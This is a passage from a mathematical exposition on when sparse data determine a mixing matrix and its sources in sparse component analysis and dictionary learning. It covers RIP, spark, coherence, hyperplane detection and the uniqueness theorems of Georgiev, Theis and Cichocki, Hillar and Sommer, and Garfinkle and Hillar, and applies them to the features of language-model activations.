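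The RIP also limits the damage from noise. Suppose that x = As plus an error of length at most ε, and that we choose the sparsest vector ŝ for which Aŝ is within ε of x. Since s itself meets that requirement, ŝ has at most k nonzero entries. Both As and Aŝ are within ε of x, so they are at most 2ε apart, and s − ŝ is 2k-sparse. The RIP then gives

‖s − ŝ‖ ≤ 2ε / √(1 − δ₂ₖ),

a result that Giryes and Elad present along with its extension to signal recovery. With δ₂ₖ = 0.5 the error in the sources is at most 2.8ε, and with δ₂ₖ = 0.99 it can reach 20ε. As Blumensath and Davies note, almost every matrix with at least 2k rows can be rescaled to make δ₂ₖ less than one, but nothing stops it from being extremely close to one.

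### Why stability depends on the number of supports

The number of measurements m needed for uniqueness depends only on the dimensions of the subspaces. With k fixed at 40, m = 80 suffices whether there are a thousand sources or a billion. Blumensath and Davies prove that stability, unlike uniqueness, requires m to grow with the logarithm of the number of subspaces.

The reason is a shortage of room. Let L be the number of subspaces, and pick one vector of length one from each, so that any two are at least Δ apart. Suppose that A stretches distances within the union by at most a factor F, and that decoding stretches them by at most a factor G. The L measurement vectors then lie in an m-dimensional ball of radius F and are at least Δ/G apart. By comparing volumes, we find that such a ball has room for at most (4FG/Δ)ᵐ points. So

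m ≥ ln L / ln(4FG/Δ).

If F, G and Δ stay fixed while L grows, m has to grow too. Blumensath and Davies show that logarithmic growth is also sufficient. A matrix with suitable random entries achieves a given RIP constant with high probability once m exceeds a multiple of k + ln L, where the multiple depends on how small the constant must be. For the set of all k-sparse vectors, ln L is roughly k ln(n/k), plus at most k.

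Dependence among the sources can help by ruling out most supports. Blumensath and Davies consider sparse vectors whose entries are arranged in a binary tree, where an entry can be nonzero only if its parent is. This pattern is common in the wavelet coefficients of images. The number of such supports has an upper limit that depends on k but not on the number of sources, n. For k = 40, the limit is about 3 × 10²¹. The same co-occurrence that causes errors in ICA can therefore make decoding easier once A is known. The general theorem of Lu and Do applies to whatever supports occur.

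### Conditions we can check

Checking whether a particular matrix has a large spark or a small RIP constant is hard, because both depend on the worst small set of columns and a direct check has to go through every set. Tropp calls the spark "notoriously difficult to estimate". A single small set of dependent columns makes the spark small, and a random sample of sets may easily miss it.

*Coherence* is much easier to compute. It is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms,

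μ = max |aᵢ·aⱼ| over i ≠ j,

if all atoms have length one. We only have to compare pairs, and the result gives a lower limit on the spark. To see why, suppose that c atoms are dependent, so that z₁a₁ + … + z_c a_c = 0, and number them so that z₁ has the largest absolute value. Taking the inner product with a₁ gives

|z₁| ≤ μ(|z₂| + … + |z_c|) ≤ (c − 1)μ|z₁|,

so c is at least 1 + 1/μ. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and every k-sparse sample determines its sources if

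k < ½(1 + 1/μ).

The same condition ensures some stability, because δ₂ₖ is never larger than (2k − 1)μ.

The price of convenience is that coherence can't be very small when there are many atoms. Tropp gives the lower limit, often called the *Welch bound*,

μ ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1))).

Once n is at least 2m, the smallest possible coherence is roughly 1/√m or a little less, so the guarantee covers only about √m active sources at best. A better proof can't remove that limit for all dictionaries, as Tropp's counterexample shows. It combines two kinds of atoms, spikes at single instants and pure waves. With m = 100 there are 100 of each, and the coherence is 0.1. Ten evenly spaced spikes add up to the same signal as ten suitable waves, so a sample with ten active sources can have two explanations that share no atoms.

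To go beyond √m, one has to use the fact that such coincidences are rare. Tropp proves that if the active values come from a continuous distribution over a support of size |S|, then almost surely no set T of other atoms can represent the same sample unless

|S| + |T| > √|S| / μ.

He also gives a result for supports chosen uniformly at random. If the atoms are spread evenly enough and μ is at most a constant divided by ln n, most supports of size up to a constant times m/ln n give a unique sparsest explanation. This size limit is nearly proportional to m. But correlated features do not have uniformly random supports. If a few combinations occur often, most of the data may come from the minority of supports that the guarantee doesn't cover.

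### A dictionary of realistic size

Suppose a model's activations have m = 768 dimensions and there are n = 4,096 features, at most k = 40 of which are active at once. The guarantees lead to very different conclusions in this case.

| Condition on A | Samples covered | Largest k |
|---|---|---|
| Generic matrix, spark 769 | Almost every | 767 |
| Generic matrix, spark 769 | Every | 384 |
| Coherence at the Welch bound, 0.0325 | Every | 15 |
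| Coherence of a typical random matrix, about 0.19 | Every | 2 or 3 |

A generic matrix has the largest possible spark, 769, because any 768 of its columns are linearly independent. Uniqueness requires only a spark above 80. Any second explanation of a 40-sparse sample would need at least 729 active sources. The problem is easy by this standard, and would be even with nearly ten times as many active sources.

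But the spark depends only on exact linear dependence, so it ignores atoms that are almost dependent. Suppose a dictionary had atoms for "red" and "square", and a third atom for "red square" that was exactly proportional to their sum. Its spark would be 3. If we moved the third atom by one part in a million, the spark could jump to 769, although no realistic measurement could detect the change. A network's feature directions are also learned in training rather than drawn at random, so we can't assume that they avoid such arrangements.

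Coherence is sensitive to near misses, but here it is far too cautious. Even if a dictionary of 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions reached the Welch bound, coherence would guarantee recovery only up to k = 15, where noise could still grow by a factor of 8.4. Covering 40 active features would require a coherence below 1/79. The Welch bound allows this for at most 875 atoms in 768 dimensions, and 4,096 atoms would need at least 2,474 dimensions.

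Tropp's results for continuous values are stronger. In a dictionary at the Welch bound, for almost every sample with 40 active features, any alternative representation that shares no atoms with the true one needs at least 155 atoms, and any alternative with 40 atoms must share at least 39 with the true support. But these figures depend on a nearly ideal dictionary. At the coherence of a random dictionary, the same formula rules out no alternatives with 40 atoms.

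The RIP would settle the question if we could evaluate it, but δ₈₀ depends on every set of 80 atoms, and there are about 10¹⁷⁰ of these, far too many to check. The theorems of Blumensath and Davies leave a wide gap, and the actual 768 dimensions fall within it. For δ₈₀ = 0.5, their necessary condition requires only 65 dimensions, fewer than the 80 that uniqueness already requires. Their sufficient condition for a random Gaussian matrix requires more than 4,096 dimensions, the number of features.

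A probably distorts lengths much less on most supports than on the worst one. For a typical set of 80 atoms from a random dictionary, standard random-matrix theory predicts that A multiplies squared lengths by factors between about 0.46 and 1.75, so sources that differ only within that set are easy to tell apart even with moderate noise. The uncertainty is about the rare sets, among the 10¹⁷⁰, for which the lower factor is close to zero. Whether these sets matter depends on which features a model uses together.

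Finding the sparsest vector that fits is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. In *Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces*, Eldar and Mishali (2008) point out that the early theorems on unions of subspaces gave no concrete recovery algorithm, and they supply one for vectors whose nonzero entries come in blocks. For ordinary sparse vectors, a sufficiently small RIP constant guarantees that basis pursuit finds the right answer. Georgiev and Cichocki saw basis pursuit fail on a random 5-by-12 matrix even though the sparsest solution was unique, so the matrix could not have had an RIP constant that small.

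Blumensath (2009) later proved that a simple iterative method works for any union of subspaces on which the measurements are suitably stable. For sparse vectors, the method adjusts its current guess to fit x better, keeps the k largest entries, sets the rest to zero and repeats. A TopK autoencoder whose encoder weights were the transpose of its dictionary would in effect carry out only the first round of this loop, so the theorem would not cover it.

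### What a known union leaves out

All of these results require us to know the union of subspaces, and they don't provide a way to learn it. This is reasonable in the applications Lu and Do had in mind, since a radar engineer knows the shape of the pulse and someone who compresses an image chooses the measurement matrix. In blind source separation, however, the samples lie in the subspaces spanned by small groups of atoms, and we would need to know A to know those subspaces.

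A good spark or RIP constant is not evidence that the matrix is correct. In the two-plane example of the first section, a wrong matrix also gave almost every sample a single 2-sparse explanation. The data in that example had only two supports, which made decoding easier but provided too little variety to locate the atoms.

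## How can sparse data reveal the mixing matrix?

If A is unknown, we have to find the subspaces from how the samples line up. Samples with the same single active source lie on a line through the origin, those with the same two active sources lie in a plane, and those with the same three lie in a three-dimensional subspace. Randomly scattered points would almost never form these patterns, so the patterns are evidence about the atoms.

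### Sources that are sometimes active alone

The simplest theorem of this kind is the one by Georgiev and Cichocki that settled the matrix in the seven-sample example. It requires at least two solo samples of every source, and no sample with several active sources may be a multiple of another sample. The proof is short. Discard any samples that are zero, rescale the rest to length one, and put two samples in the same group if they are equal or differ only in sign. All the solo samples of source i are multiples of aᵢ, so they form one group with at least two members. A sample with several active sources is alone in its group. The groups with two or more members therefore match the sources one to one, and the direction of each group is an atom. Any other matrix that explains the data and meets the conditions must produce the same groups, so it has the same atoms. (The argument also needs no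 two atoms to be parallel, which the theorem leaves unstated.)

This proof also gives an algorithm, which compares every pair of samples and doesn't require n in advance. The result doesn't depend on how often sources occur together, so two sources could share 99% of their active samples. The algorithm fails, however, when sources keep a fixed ratio. If sources 1 and 2 often appear together and source 1 is always exactly twice as strong, the direction 2a₁ + a₂ repeats and looks like an atom. A second theorem in the same paper allows some repetition. For instance, if every source is active alone in at least ten samples, a mixed direction may occur up to nine times, and the atoms are the n directions that occur most often.

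A transform can sometimes make data sparse. Georgiev and Cichocki mixed three landscape images into three blends with a nearly singular matrix. The images have few zeros, but a wavelet transform, which records differences between neighbouring pixels, turns most of an image into values near zero. Because the transform is linear and acts on each blend separately, it leaves the mixing matrix unchanged. A single row of 320 wavelet coefficients was enough to recover the matrix very precisely. They also report precise recovery in an underdetermined example where at most two sources were active at a time and each was active alone at only ten instants.

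Solo samples become rare as the number of active sources grows. If each of the 4,096 features in the previous section's realistically sized dictionary is active independently in 40 out of every 4,096 samples, the chance that an active feature is the only one active in its sample is about one in 3 × 10¹⁷. Correlation between features could raise or lower this chance, but it would have to raise it enormously to make solo samples common. *Estimating the mixing matrix in Sparse Component Analysis (SCA)* notes that most algorithms at the time nonetheless required each sample to have at most one dominant source.

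### From lines to hyperplanes

Georgiev, Theis and Cichocki removed the need for solo samples in *Blind source separation and sparse component analysis* (2004) and in a journal letter, *Sparse component analysis and blind source separation of underdetermined mixtures* (2005). Their theorem allows up to m − 1 active sources per sample. Any m − 1 linearly independent atoms span a *hyperplane*, a subspace one dimension smaller than the measurement space. With m sources active at once, the samples could fill the whole space, leaving no hyperplanes to detect.

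The theorem says that the data determine A, up to order and scale, under these conditions:

- Every m-by-m submatrix of A is invertible.
- Each sample has at most m − 1 active sources.
- Every combination of m − 1 sources is well represented in the data.

*An Efficient K-SCA Based Underdetermined Channel Identification Algorithm for Online Applications* (Eqlimi and Makkiabadi, 2015) spells out the last condition. For each combination of sources, there must be at least m samples in which all the other sources are inactive, and these samples must span the hyperplane.

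To recover the mixing matrix, we first find all the hyperplanes that contain the data, one for each choice of m − 1 sources out of n. We then look for lines where many of these hyperplanes intersect. Each atom lies on every hyperplane whose m − 1 sources include its own, so it lies on one hyperplane for each choice of m − 2 sources from the other n − 1.

For example, the four atoms used earlier are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), so m = 3 and n = 4. With k = 2, the samples fill six planes. These form three pairs, and the two planes in each pair have no atom in common.

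| Active sources | Plane | Other two sources | Plane | Where the planes meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | x₃ = 0 | 3 and 4 | x₁ = x₂ | (1, 1, 0) |
| 1 and 3 | x₂ = 0 | 2 and 4 | x₁ = x₃ | (1, 0, 1) |
| 2 and 3 | x₁ = 0 | 1 and 4 | x₂ = x₃ | (0, 1, 1) |

The six planes make 15 pairs. Each atom lies on three of the planes. The first atom, a₁, for example, lies on x₃ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₂ = x₃. Those three planes make three pairs, all of which meet along a₁, so the four atoms account for 12 of the 15 intersections. The other three are the lines in the last column of the table. No source points along them, so they are false atoms. They are also the lines on which a sample had two 2-sparse explanations when A was known. An algorithm that accepted every intersection would return seven directions. Counting the planes through each line separates the atoms, which lie on three planes each, from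 the false atoms, which lie on only two.

In three dimensions, counting the planes through each line always distinguishes atoms from false lines. Two planes that share an atom meet only along that atom, so the planes through a false line must come from pairs of sources with no member in common. At most n/2 planes can therefore pass through a false line, compared with n − 1 through every atom.

This procedure doesn't depend on how the sources are distributed within a plane. They may be correlated or skewed, and some pairs may be a thousand times more common than others. If a pair is rare, we just have to wait longer for enough samples of it. The theorem's only requirements for the joint distribution are that every combination occurs and that its samples don't all lie in a smaller subspace.

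### Detecting the hyperplanes

*A bilinear algorithm for sparse representations* (2007) describes finding the mixing matrix A as the most difficult part of the problem and reduces it to clustering samples by hyperplane. Fitting hyperplanes to samples that are already grouped is routine, as is assigning samples to known hyperplanes, but methods that alternate between these two steps can get stuck in a bad solution.

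Theis and colleagues avoid this with the Hough transform, a technique for finding lines and other shapes in images. In three dimensions, a plane through the origin has a normal direction with two angles, φ and θ. A sample x lies on the plane when

cot θ = −(x₁ cos φ + x₂ sin φ) / x₃.

For a given sample, this equation describes a curve in the space of angles whose points represent all the planes that pass through the sample. The curves of samples on the same plane cross at one point. The algorithm divides the space of angles into a grid, adds one vote per sample to every cell on that sample's curve, and takes the cells with the most votes as the planes.

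In the experiment with four sources and three measurements, the grid had 360 steps per angle, and all six planes appeared as clear peaks. The error in the recovered matrix was 0.040, where zero means perfect recovery. When Theis and colleagues added 1% noise, the curves of a plane no longer crossed at exactly one point, so they used a coarser grid of 180 steps to merge nearby crossings, and the error rose to 0.12. They also replaced 80% of the original 1,000 samples with random ones that had all four sources active. The error was again 0.040, even though an average of only about 33 good samples per plane remained. The outliers' votes spread over the whole grid, so the six peaks formed by the good samples still stood out.

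The error was the same with and without outliers, which suggests that the half-degree grid limited the accuracy. Eqlimi and Makkiabadi make the same criticism of the method. The outliers also had no structure of their own, whereas dense samples clustered around another plane would produce a false peak.

The later paper *Underdetermined Blind Identification via k-Sparse Component Analysis* (Eqlimi, Makkiabadi and colleagues, 2023) uses *random sample consensus* (RANSAC). The method picks k samples at random, computes the subspace they span and counts how many other samples lie close to it. After many draws, it keeps the subspace with the most samples near it, removes those samples and repeats the process until it has one subspace for every combination of k sources. It then uses RANSAC again to find the atoms. An atom is perpendicular to the normals of all the hyperplanes that contain it, so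 those normals lie in a hyperplane of their own, which can be detected in the same way.

With m = 3, n = 5, k = 2 and 2,000 noiseless samples, there are ten planes, with four through each atom. Over 100 trials, the angles between the true and estimated atoms totaled 0.000012 degrees on average, and each run took 0.1 seconds. The subspace clustering method from *Estimating the mixing matrix in Sparse Component Analysis (SCA)* had an error of 0.013 degrees and took 7.3 seconds, while a plane clustering method had an error of 0.21 degrees and took 3.3 seconds. Exactly m − 1 sources were active in every sample in these tests, so there were no solo samples. Eqlimi and colleagues then gave the inactive sources small random values instead of zeros. Their method still found almost all the atoms accurately when these values had a standard deviation of 0.001, though the error grew with the noise and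 the number of sources.

### Why these methods do not scale

Theis and colleagues emphasize that their algorithm's running time is proportional to the number of samples and doesn't depend on the number of sources. *Robust sparse component analysis based on a generalized hough transform* (2007), the journal version, repeats this and adds that searching the whole grid avoids local minima. But specifying a hyperplane in m dimensions takes m − 1 angles, so the grid grows exponentially with m. At 360 steps per angle, three dimensions need 129,600 cells and ten dimensions need about 10²³. Also, only the voting time is independent of the number of sources, since the number of peaks to find does depend on it.

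RANSAC doesn't need a grid, but when there are many subspaces, randomly drawn samples rarely all fall in the same one. With m = 3 and n = 5, two random samples fall in the same plane about one time in ten if all pairs are equally common. With m = 6 and n = 10, there are 252 hyperplanes, and the chance that five random samples share one is 1/252⁴, or about one in four billion. Eqlimi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is impractical for large problems and call large-scale recovery an open challenge.

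At the size of a language model, the amount of data required is a bigger obstacle than computing time. With 768 dimensions and 4,096 features, there are about 10⁸⁵⁶ hyperplanes. If only 40 features are active at a time, we could look for 40-dimensional subspaces instead, but there are still about 3 × 10⁹⁶ of them. No data set could contain a sample from each, so a theorem that requires every combination of features to occur can't apply at this scale, whatever algorithm we use.

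### Nine samples with two explanations

The hyperplane theorem also has a flaw when there are few samples. Cohen and Gillis found it in the *complete* case, where there are as many sources as measurements (m = n) and A is invertible. According to the theorem, uniqueness holds in this case if exactly n − 1 sources are active in each sample and every hyperplane contains at least n samples, any n − 1 of them linearly independent. For n = 3, that means three samples in different directions on each of three planes.

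Cohen and Gillis drew a counterexample with nine points. In the whole-number version below, each sample lies on both the plane named at the start of its row and the plane named at the top of its column.

| | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 0 | x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ = 0 | x₁ + 3x₂ + 9x₃ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | (0, 1, −1) | (0, 2, −1) | (0, 3, −1) |
| x₂ = 0 | (1, 0, −1) | (4, 0, −1) | (9, 0, −1) |
| x₃ = 0 | (1, −1, 0) | (2, −1, 0) | (3, −1, 0) |

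The row planes intersect in the coordinate axes, a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0, 1, 0) and a₃ = (0, 0, 1). The column planes intersect in b₁ = (6, −5, 1), b₂ = (3, −4, 1) and b₃ = (2, −3, 1). Every sample is a combination of two atoms from either set. The one in the top left corner, for instance, is

(0, 1, −1) = a₂ − a₃ = 2b₂ − 3b₃.

Both sets of planes satisfy the conditions of the theorem, and the data give no reason to prefer one to the other.

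This shows that the theorem fails for some data sets, but it doesn't refute the idea of intersecting hyperplanes, and it matters little for random data. The failure requires each column plane to contain one sample from each row. Two samples from different rows determine that plane, which intersects the third row's plane in a single line. A third sample drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of landing on that line. Cohen and Gillis conclude that most data sets with three samples per plane are identifiable. But their theorems don't cover noise, and measurement error makes it hard to rule out a different set of planes that almost fits.

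A different arrangement of nine samples always determines the three planes. It has four samples in different directions on one plane, three more on a second plane and two more on a third, with no sample also lying on an earlier plane. Every valid factorisation must include the first plane, because any other plane meets it in a line containing at most one of its four samples, so three other planes would cover at most three. The remaining two planes must cover the next three samples. If neither were the true second plane, they would cover at most two, so the second plane is fixed as well. The last two samples then fix the third. By the same reasoning, adding one sample such as (0, 1, 1) to the table above rules out the column planes.

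If we know that the sources are never negative, three samples can be enough to determine a plane. After suitable rescaling, the three atoms form the corners of a triangle, and samples with two active sources lie on its sides. A line crosses the triangle's outline at most twice unless it runs along a side, so three samples on one line must lie along a side. Cohen and Gillis leave the extension to higher dimensions for later work.

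### The pigeonhole bound

The argument for four samples uses the pigeonhole principle and extends to any n and k. Let H be a true hyperplane that contains M samples, any n − 1 of which are linearly independent. Suppose another valid factorisation has n hyperplanes, none of which is H.

Each of these hyperplanes can contain at most n − 2 of the samples on H, because n − 1 independent samples would span H. If we count how many samples each hyperplane contains and add up the counts, the total is therefore at most n(n − 2). But each sample has at least n − k inactive sources, and every inactive source puts the sample on one hyperplane, the one that the other n − 1 atoms span. The total is thus at least (n − k)M, so

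M ≤ n(n − 2)/(n − k).

If H contains more samples than this, it must belong to every valid factorisation. Once we know all n hyperplanes, we can intersect every set of n − 1 of them to get the atoms and then invert A to get the sources.

A sample with n − k inactive sources counts towards n − k hyperplanes at once, so the total number of samples that the argument requires is of order

n³/(n − k)².

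The samples also have to be well spread over the hyperplanes. For n = 100 and k = 40, the condition requires 164 suitable samples on each hyperplane. Each sample counts toward 60 hyperplanes, so the total required is at least 274 samples. An earlier theorem by Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, as Cohen and Gillis describe it, requires k + 1 samples in every subspace that k atoms span, which here means 41 samples in each of about 10²⁸ subspaces. If the proportion of inactive sources stays fixed as n grows, the new bound grows only linearly with n.

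Fewer samples are enough because we only need to find n hyperplanes, which we can do without seeing every support. The bound is less favourable when almost all sources are active. For k = n − 1 it is of order n³, and Cohen and Gillis show that no guarantee based only on the number of samples per hyperplane can do much better. They take two random matrices, each with its own n hyperplanes, and place n − 2 samples on every intersection of a hyperplane from one with a hyperplane from the other. Both matrices then fit all n²(n − 2) samples. For n = 4, both fit the same 32 samples, with eight on each hyperplane.

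Spreading the samples unevenly can help even here. As in the 4 + 3 + 2 arrangement, we can identify the hyperplanes one after another, each from fewer samples than the one before. For n = 4, hyperplanes with 9, 7, 5 and 3 samples are enough, provided that the samples on each hyperplane are in general position and avoid the earlier hyperplanes. The total is 24 samples, fewer than the 32 that failed when spread evenly.

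### More atoms than dimensions

Cohen and Gillis leave overcomplete dictionaries for future work and expect them to require drastically more samples. There is now a hyperplane for every choice of m − 1 atoms, instead of n hyperplanes in total, and knowing A no longer immediately gives the sources. The pigeonhole argument still applies. In the smallest case, with m = 3, n = 4 and k = 2, a rival matrix has at most six planes. If a true plane is not among them, each of the six contains samples from that plane in at most one direction. If the samples on a true plane lie in seven different directions, any rival matrix must therefore include that plane.

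Even six samples per plane do not always determine the mixing matrix. Two random matrices each define six planes, and the planes of one meet the planes of the other in 36 lines. If one sample lies on each line, every plane contains six samples in different directions, twice as many as the theorem by Georgiev, Theis and Cichocki requires, yet both matrices fit the data. The theorem's sample count is therefore too low for overcomplete mixtures as well, although this again takes a coincidence that random data would almost never produce.

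Cohen and Gillis also remark that in three dimensions with four atoms, four well-chosen planes out of the six are enough, as long as each atom lies where two of them meet. This is true if we know which intersections are atoms, but we may not be able to determine that from the planes alone. In the four-atom example, suppose that sources 2 and 4 are never active together, so that the plane x₁ = x₃ is missing. The atoms a₁ and a₃ still lie on three planes each, but a₂ and a₄ now lie on only two, like the false lines (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). If we replace a₂ and a₄ with those two lines, the new matrix has invertible 3-by-3 submatrices and explains every sample on the remaining five planes with two active sources. More samples cannot rule out this matrix unless sources 2 and 4 are active together in some of them.

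## Which patterns of co-occurrence still allow recovery?

Recovery does not always require every combination of sources to occur. The last example failed because sources 2 and 4 never occurred together and because there were only three measurements. In three dimensions, the plane of a₁ and a₂ has to meet the plane of a₃ and a₄ in a line, and the false atoms lay along lines of this kind. If the four atoms were linearly independent in four dimensions, these two planes would meet only at the origin. The five planes that do occur would then meet only along the true atoms, and we could find all four atoms without ever seeing sources 2 and 4 together.

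With enough measurements, then, some combinations can be missing. A series of theorems since 2006 has shown that almost all of them can be.

### When every combination occurs

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved that sparse data can determine an overcomplete matrix up to order and scale. *Blind Compressed Sensing Over a Structured Union of Subspaces* (2011) restates their conditions:

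- Every sample has k active sources, and spark(A) > 2k.
- Every combination of k atoms produces at least k + 1 samples.
- Any k + 1 samples from the same combination span exactly k dimensions, and any k + 1 samples from different combinations span k + 1 dimensions.

The last condition, *non-degeneracy*, means that whenever a k-dimensional subspace contains k + 1 samples, that subspace is the span of k atoms. In principle, we could therefore find all the subspaces by testing every group of k + 1 samples. The previous section's nine samples with two explanations are degenerate because each column plane contains three samples from three different row planes.

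Cohen and Gillis object that non-degeneracy, though not restrictive in practice, basically amounts to assuming uniqueness from the start. Hillar and Sommer (2011) point out in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that the theorem also compares A only with alternative matrices that meet similar conditions. It doesn't exclude an alternative with a small spark, or one that uses some of its supports only once or twice.

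Hillar and Sommer removed these assumptions with a counting argument. Suppose that a rival matrix B, also with n atoms, explains every sample using at most k of them. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the n atoms, so B has C(n, k) possible supports of size k. If at least k·C(n, k) samples share a true support S, then at least k of them must also share a rival support S′. If these k samples are linearly independent, they span the same space as the atoms in S. They also lie in the span of the k rival atoms in S′, which has dimension at most k, so the two spans are equal.

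This holds for every support, so the atoms can be recovered by intersecting the spans of the supports. The spans of two supports that share k − 1 sources meet in a subspace of dimension k − 1. Intersecting those subspaces gives subspaces of dimension k − 2, and so on down to single lines. The only condition on A is that its spark exceeds 2k, and there is no condition on B beyond its size.

This takes k·C(n, k)² samples in total. Hillar and Sommer also show that k + 1 samples per support are enough if the active values are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. In that case, with probability one, k + 1 samples are linearly dependent only if they share a support, so non-degeneracy follows from the random values and doesn't have to be assumed separately. This version still requires all C(n, k) supports to occur.

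### Supports with one source in common

Most of those supports are redundant. We can find a source's atom from a few supports that share only that source, without descending one dimension at a time. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, say that a family of supports has the *singleton intersection property* if, for every source, the supports that contain it have no other source in common.

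We can also check the property one pair of sources at a time. It fails for source i exactly when some other source j belongs to every support that contains i. So it holds for all sources if, in every pair, each source is active at least once without the other.

Let H be a family of supports with k sources each. The theorem of Garfinkle and Hillar has four conditions:

- H has the singleton intersection property.
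- Every source belongs to the same number of supports in H. Call this number r.
- A is one-to-one on the vectors whose nonzero entries lie in the union of any two supports in H.
- For each support in H, the data contain more than (k − 1)·C(n′, k) samples, and the source vectors of any k of them are linearly independent.

Here n′ is the number of atoms in the rival matrix B, which may be larger than n. Suppose that for every sample there is a k-sparse vector ŝ for which Bŝ is within ε of As, and that ε is below a limit given in the next subsection. Then n′ is at least n. If n′(r − 1) < nr, at least

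n − (r − 1)(n′ − n)

of the atoms of A match atoms of B, up to order and scale, with an error of at most C₁ε. The constant C₁ depends on A, on H and on the source values.

If n′ = n, the guarantee covers all the atoms. Each extra atom reduces the number of guaranteed matches by at most r − 1. n′ needs some upper limit, because a matrix with one atom per sample would fit any data with k = 1.

The proof is easiest to follow when ε = 0 and n′ = n. By the same counting as before, the span of each support S in H equals the span of some k rival atoms. Since A is one-to-one on unions of two supports, the spans of several supports meet only in the span of the atoms they share. Each rival atom b helps to form at most r of these spans. If b helped to form r + 1 of them, it would lie in their intersection, which contains only zero because no source belongs to r + 1 supports.

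The number of supports times k is nr, because each of the n sources belongs to r supports. The n rival atoms have to fill these nr places, so each helps to form exactly r spans. The r spans that a rival atom b helps to form all contain b, so their supports must share a source. Only r supports contain that source, so these are all of them. By the singleton intersection property, their spans meet only in the line along that source's atom, so b lies on that line. Two rival atoms can't lie on the same line, because they would then belong to the same groups of k atoms, and the atoms in each group are linearly independent. So B contains a multiple of every atom of A.

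Garfinkle and Hillar's recovery theorem doesn't require the spark of A to exceed 2k. In their example, m = 5, n = 6 and k = 2. The first five atoms are the coordinate directions, and the sixth is a₁ + a₃ + a₅. Only neighbouring pairs of sources occur, with source 6 next to source 1. The atoms a₁, a₃, a₅ and a₆ are linearly dependent, so the spark is 4 and some 2-sparse samples have two explanations, such as a₆ − a₅ = a₁ + a₃. But no two neighbouring pairs together make up sources 1, 3, 5 and 6, so the theorem still identifies the matrix. As in the seven-sample example of the first section, the data can determine the matrix without determining the sources of every sample.

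### Noise

The theorem also covers measurement errors. If each measurement differs from As by at most η, and B reproduces each measurement to within η, then B reproduces each As to within 2η. We can therefore take ε = 2η. The constant in the error bound is

C₁ = (r + 1) max‖aⱼ‖ / ((1 − ξ)λ).

The number λ is close to 0 if some k samples from the same support are almost linearly dependent. The number ξ lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 1 as the spans of different supports meet at smaller angles. When λ is near 0 or ξ is near 1, a small error in the samples can cause a large error in an estimated atom.

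The limit on ε is L₂/C₁, where L₂ is the smallest value of ‖As‖/(√2‖s‖) over all nonzero 2-sparse vectors s. Garfinkle and Hillar show with a simple case why some limit is necessary. Let k = 1, let the atoms be perpendicular with length one, and suppose that each source is active alone with value 1. Then C₁ = 1 and the limit is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If we allow an error that large, another dictionary can replace both a₁ and a₂ with their average, which is exactly 1/√2 away from each of them, and have one atom left unused.

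If the spark of A exceeds 2k, the theorem bounds the error in the sources as well. Let L₂ₖ be the smallest value of ‖As‖/(√(2k)‖s‖) over 2k-sparse vectors. If n′ = n and ε is less than L₂ₖ/C₁, the absolute errors in the sources of a sample add up to at most

ε(1 + C₁‖s‖₁) / (L₂ₖ − C₁ε).

For small ε, both bounds are proportional to the noise, a scaling that Garfinkle and Hillar describe as essentially optimal. The constants may still be very large, and there is no known fast way to compute them in general, so we can't easily tell whether a real data set meets the limit.

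### Neighbours on a ring

A ring of twelve sources shows how much correlation the theorem allows. The active sources are always a run of four neighbours, such as 1–4, 2–5 or 11–2, and every run is equally frequent. Each source belongs to four runs, and each adjacent source belongs to three of those. So when a source is active, each adjacent source is active 75% of the time, each source two places away 50%, and each source three places away 25%. In the earlier example with uniform amplitudes, ICA returned the wrong directions once two sources occurred together more than 60% of the time.

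Yet all twelve atoms are identifiable. Runs 1–4 and 4–7 share only source 4, and every other source is likewise the last member of one run and the first member of another. Two runs together contain at most eight sources, so a generic matrix with m = 8 measurements is one-to-one on vectors supported on any two runs. In eight dimensions, two unrelated four-dimensional subspaces would generally meet only at the origin, but the spans of runs 1–4 and 4–7 meet in the line spanned by a₄.

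*Sparsity Induced Identifiability in Matrix Tri-Factorisation* (2026) applies the same idea to individual samples. It calls two samples whose supports share exactly one source a *unique intersection pair*, and finding these pairs is a key step in its method for estimating atoms. On this ring, one in six pairs of samples is a unique intersection pair.

Only 12 of the 495 combinations of four sources occur, and they don't have to occur equally often. Source 1 is active without source 2 only in the run 10–1, and source 2 is active without source 1 only in the run 2–5. If these two runs were a hundred times rarer than the others, each of the two sources would be active in 99.7% of the samples where the other is active. Both would still be identifiable if we collected enough samples of the rare runs.

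The number of supports can be smaller than the number of sources. Garfinkle and Hillar arrange n sources in a square grid and use each row and each column as a support, so each source is the only one that its row and column share. With 4,096 sources and k = 64, this takes 128 supports, and each source occurs with only 126 of the other 4,095. The theorem of Georgiev, Theis and Cichocki, by contrast, requires every combination of m − 1 sources.

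### Sources that never come apart

Now suppose sources 1 and 2 always occur together. Every support that contains one contains the other, so the singleton intersection property fails for both. As in the two-plane example of the first section, any basis of the plane that their atoms span fits the data, because we can replace the two atoms by the columns of [a₁ a₂]M and their values by M⁻¹(s₁, s₂) for any invertible 2-by-2 matrix M. If no other source always occurs with this pair, we can still identify the plane from the data.

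Sparsity gives no further information here, but independence might. Suppose that in some samples only sources 1 and 2 are active, and that their amplitudes in those samples are independent. Comon's theorem then implies that the two directions are identifiable, unless both amplitudes are Gaussian.

The ambiguity is smaller when only one of the sources depends on the other. For example, a network might have a general feature for "animal" and a specific feature for "dog". Texts about other animals activate "animal" alone, but "dog" never occurs without "animal". Let source 1 be the general feature and source 2 the specific one. For any number t,

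a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ = a₁(s₁ − ts₂) + (a₂ + ta₁)s₂.

So we can add t times the general atom to the specific atom, for any t, as long as we subtract ts₂ from the general source. When "dog" is inactive, s₂ = 0 and nothing changes. When "dog" is active, "animal" is too, so changing s₁ to s₁ − ts₂ activates no new source. Every support therefore stays the same, except when s₁ happens to equal ts₂. We can't determine from the data which direction in the plane belongs to "dog", only that it isn't a₁.

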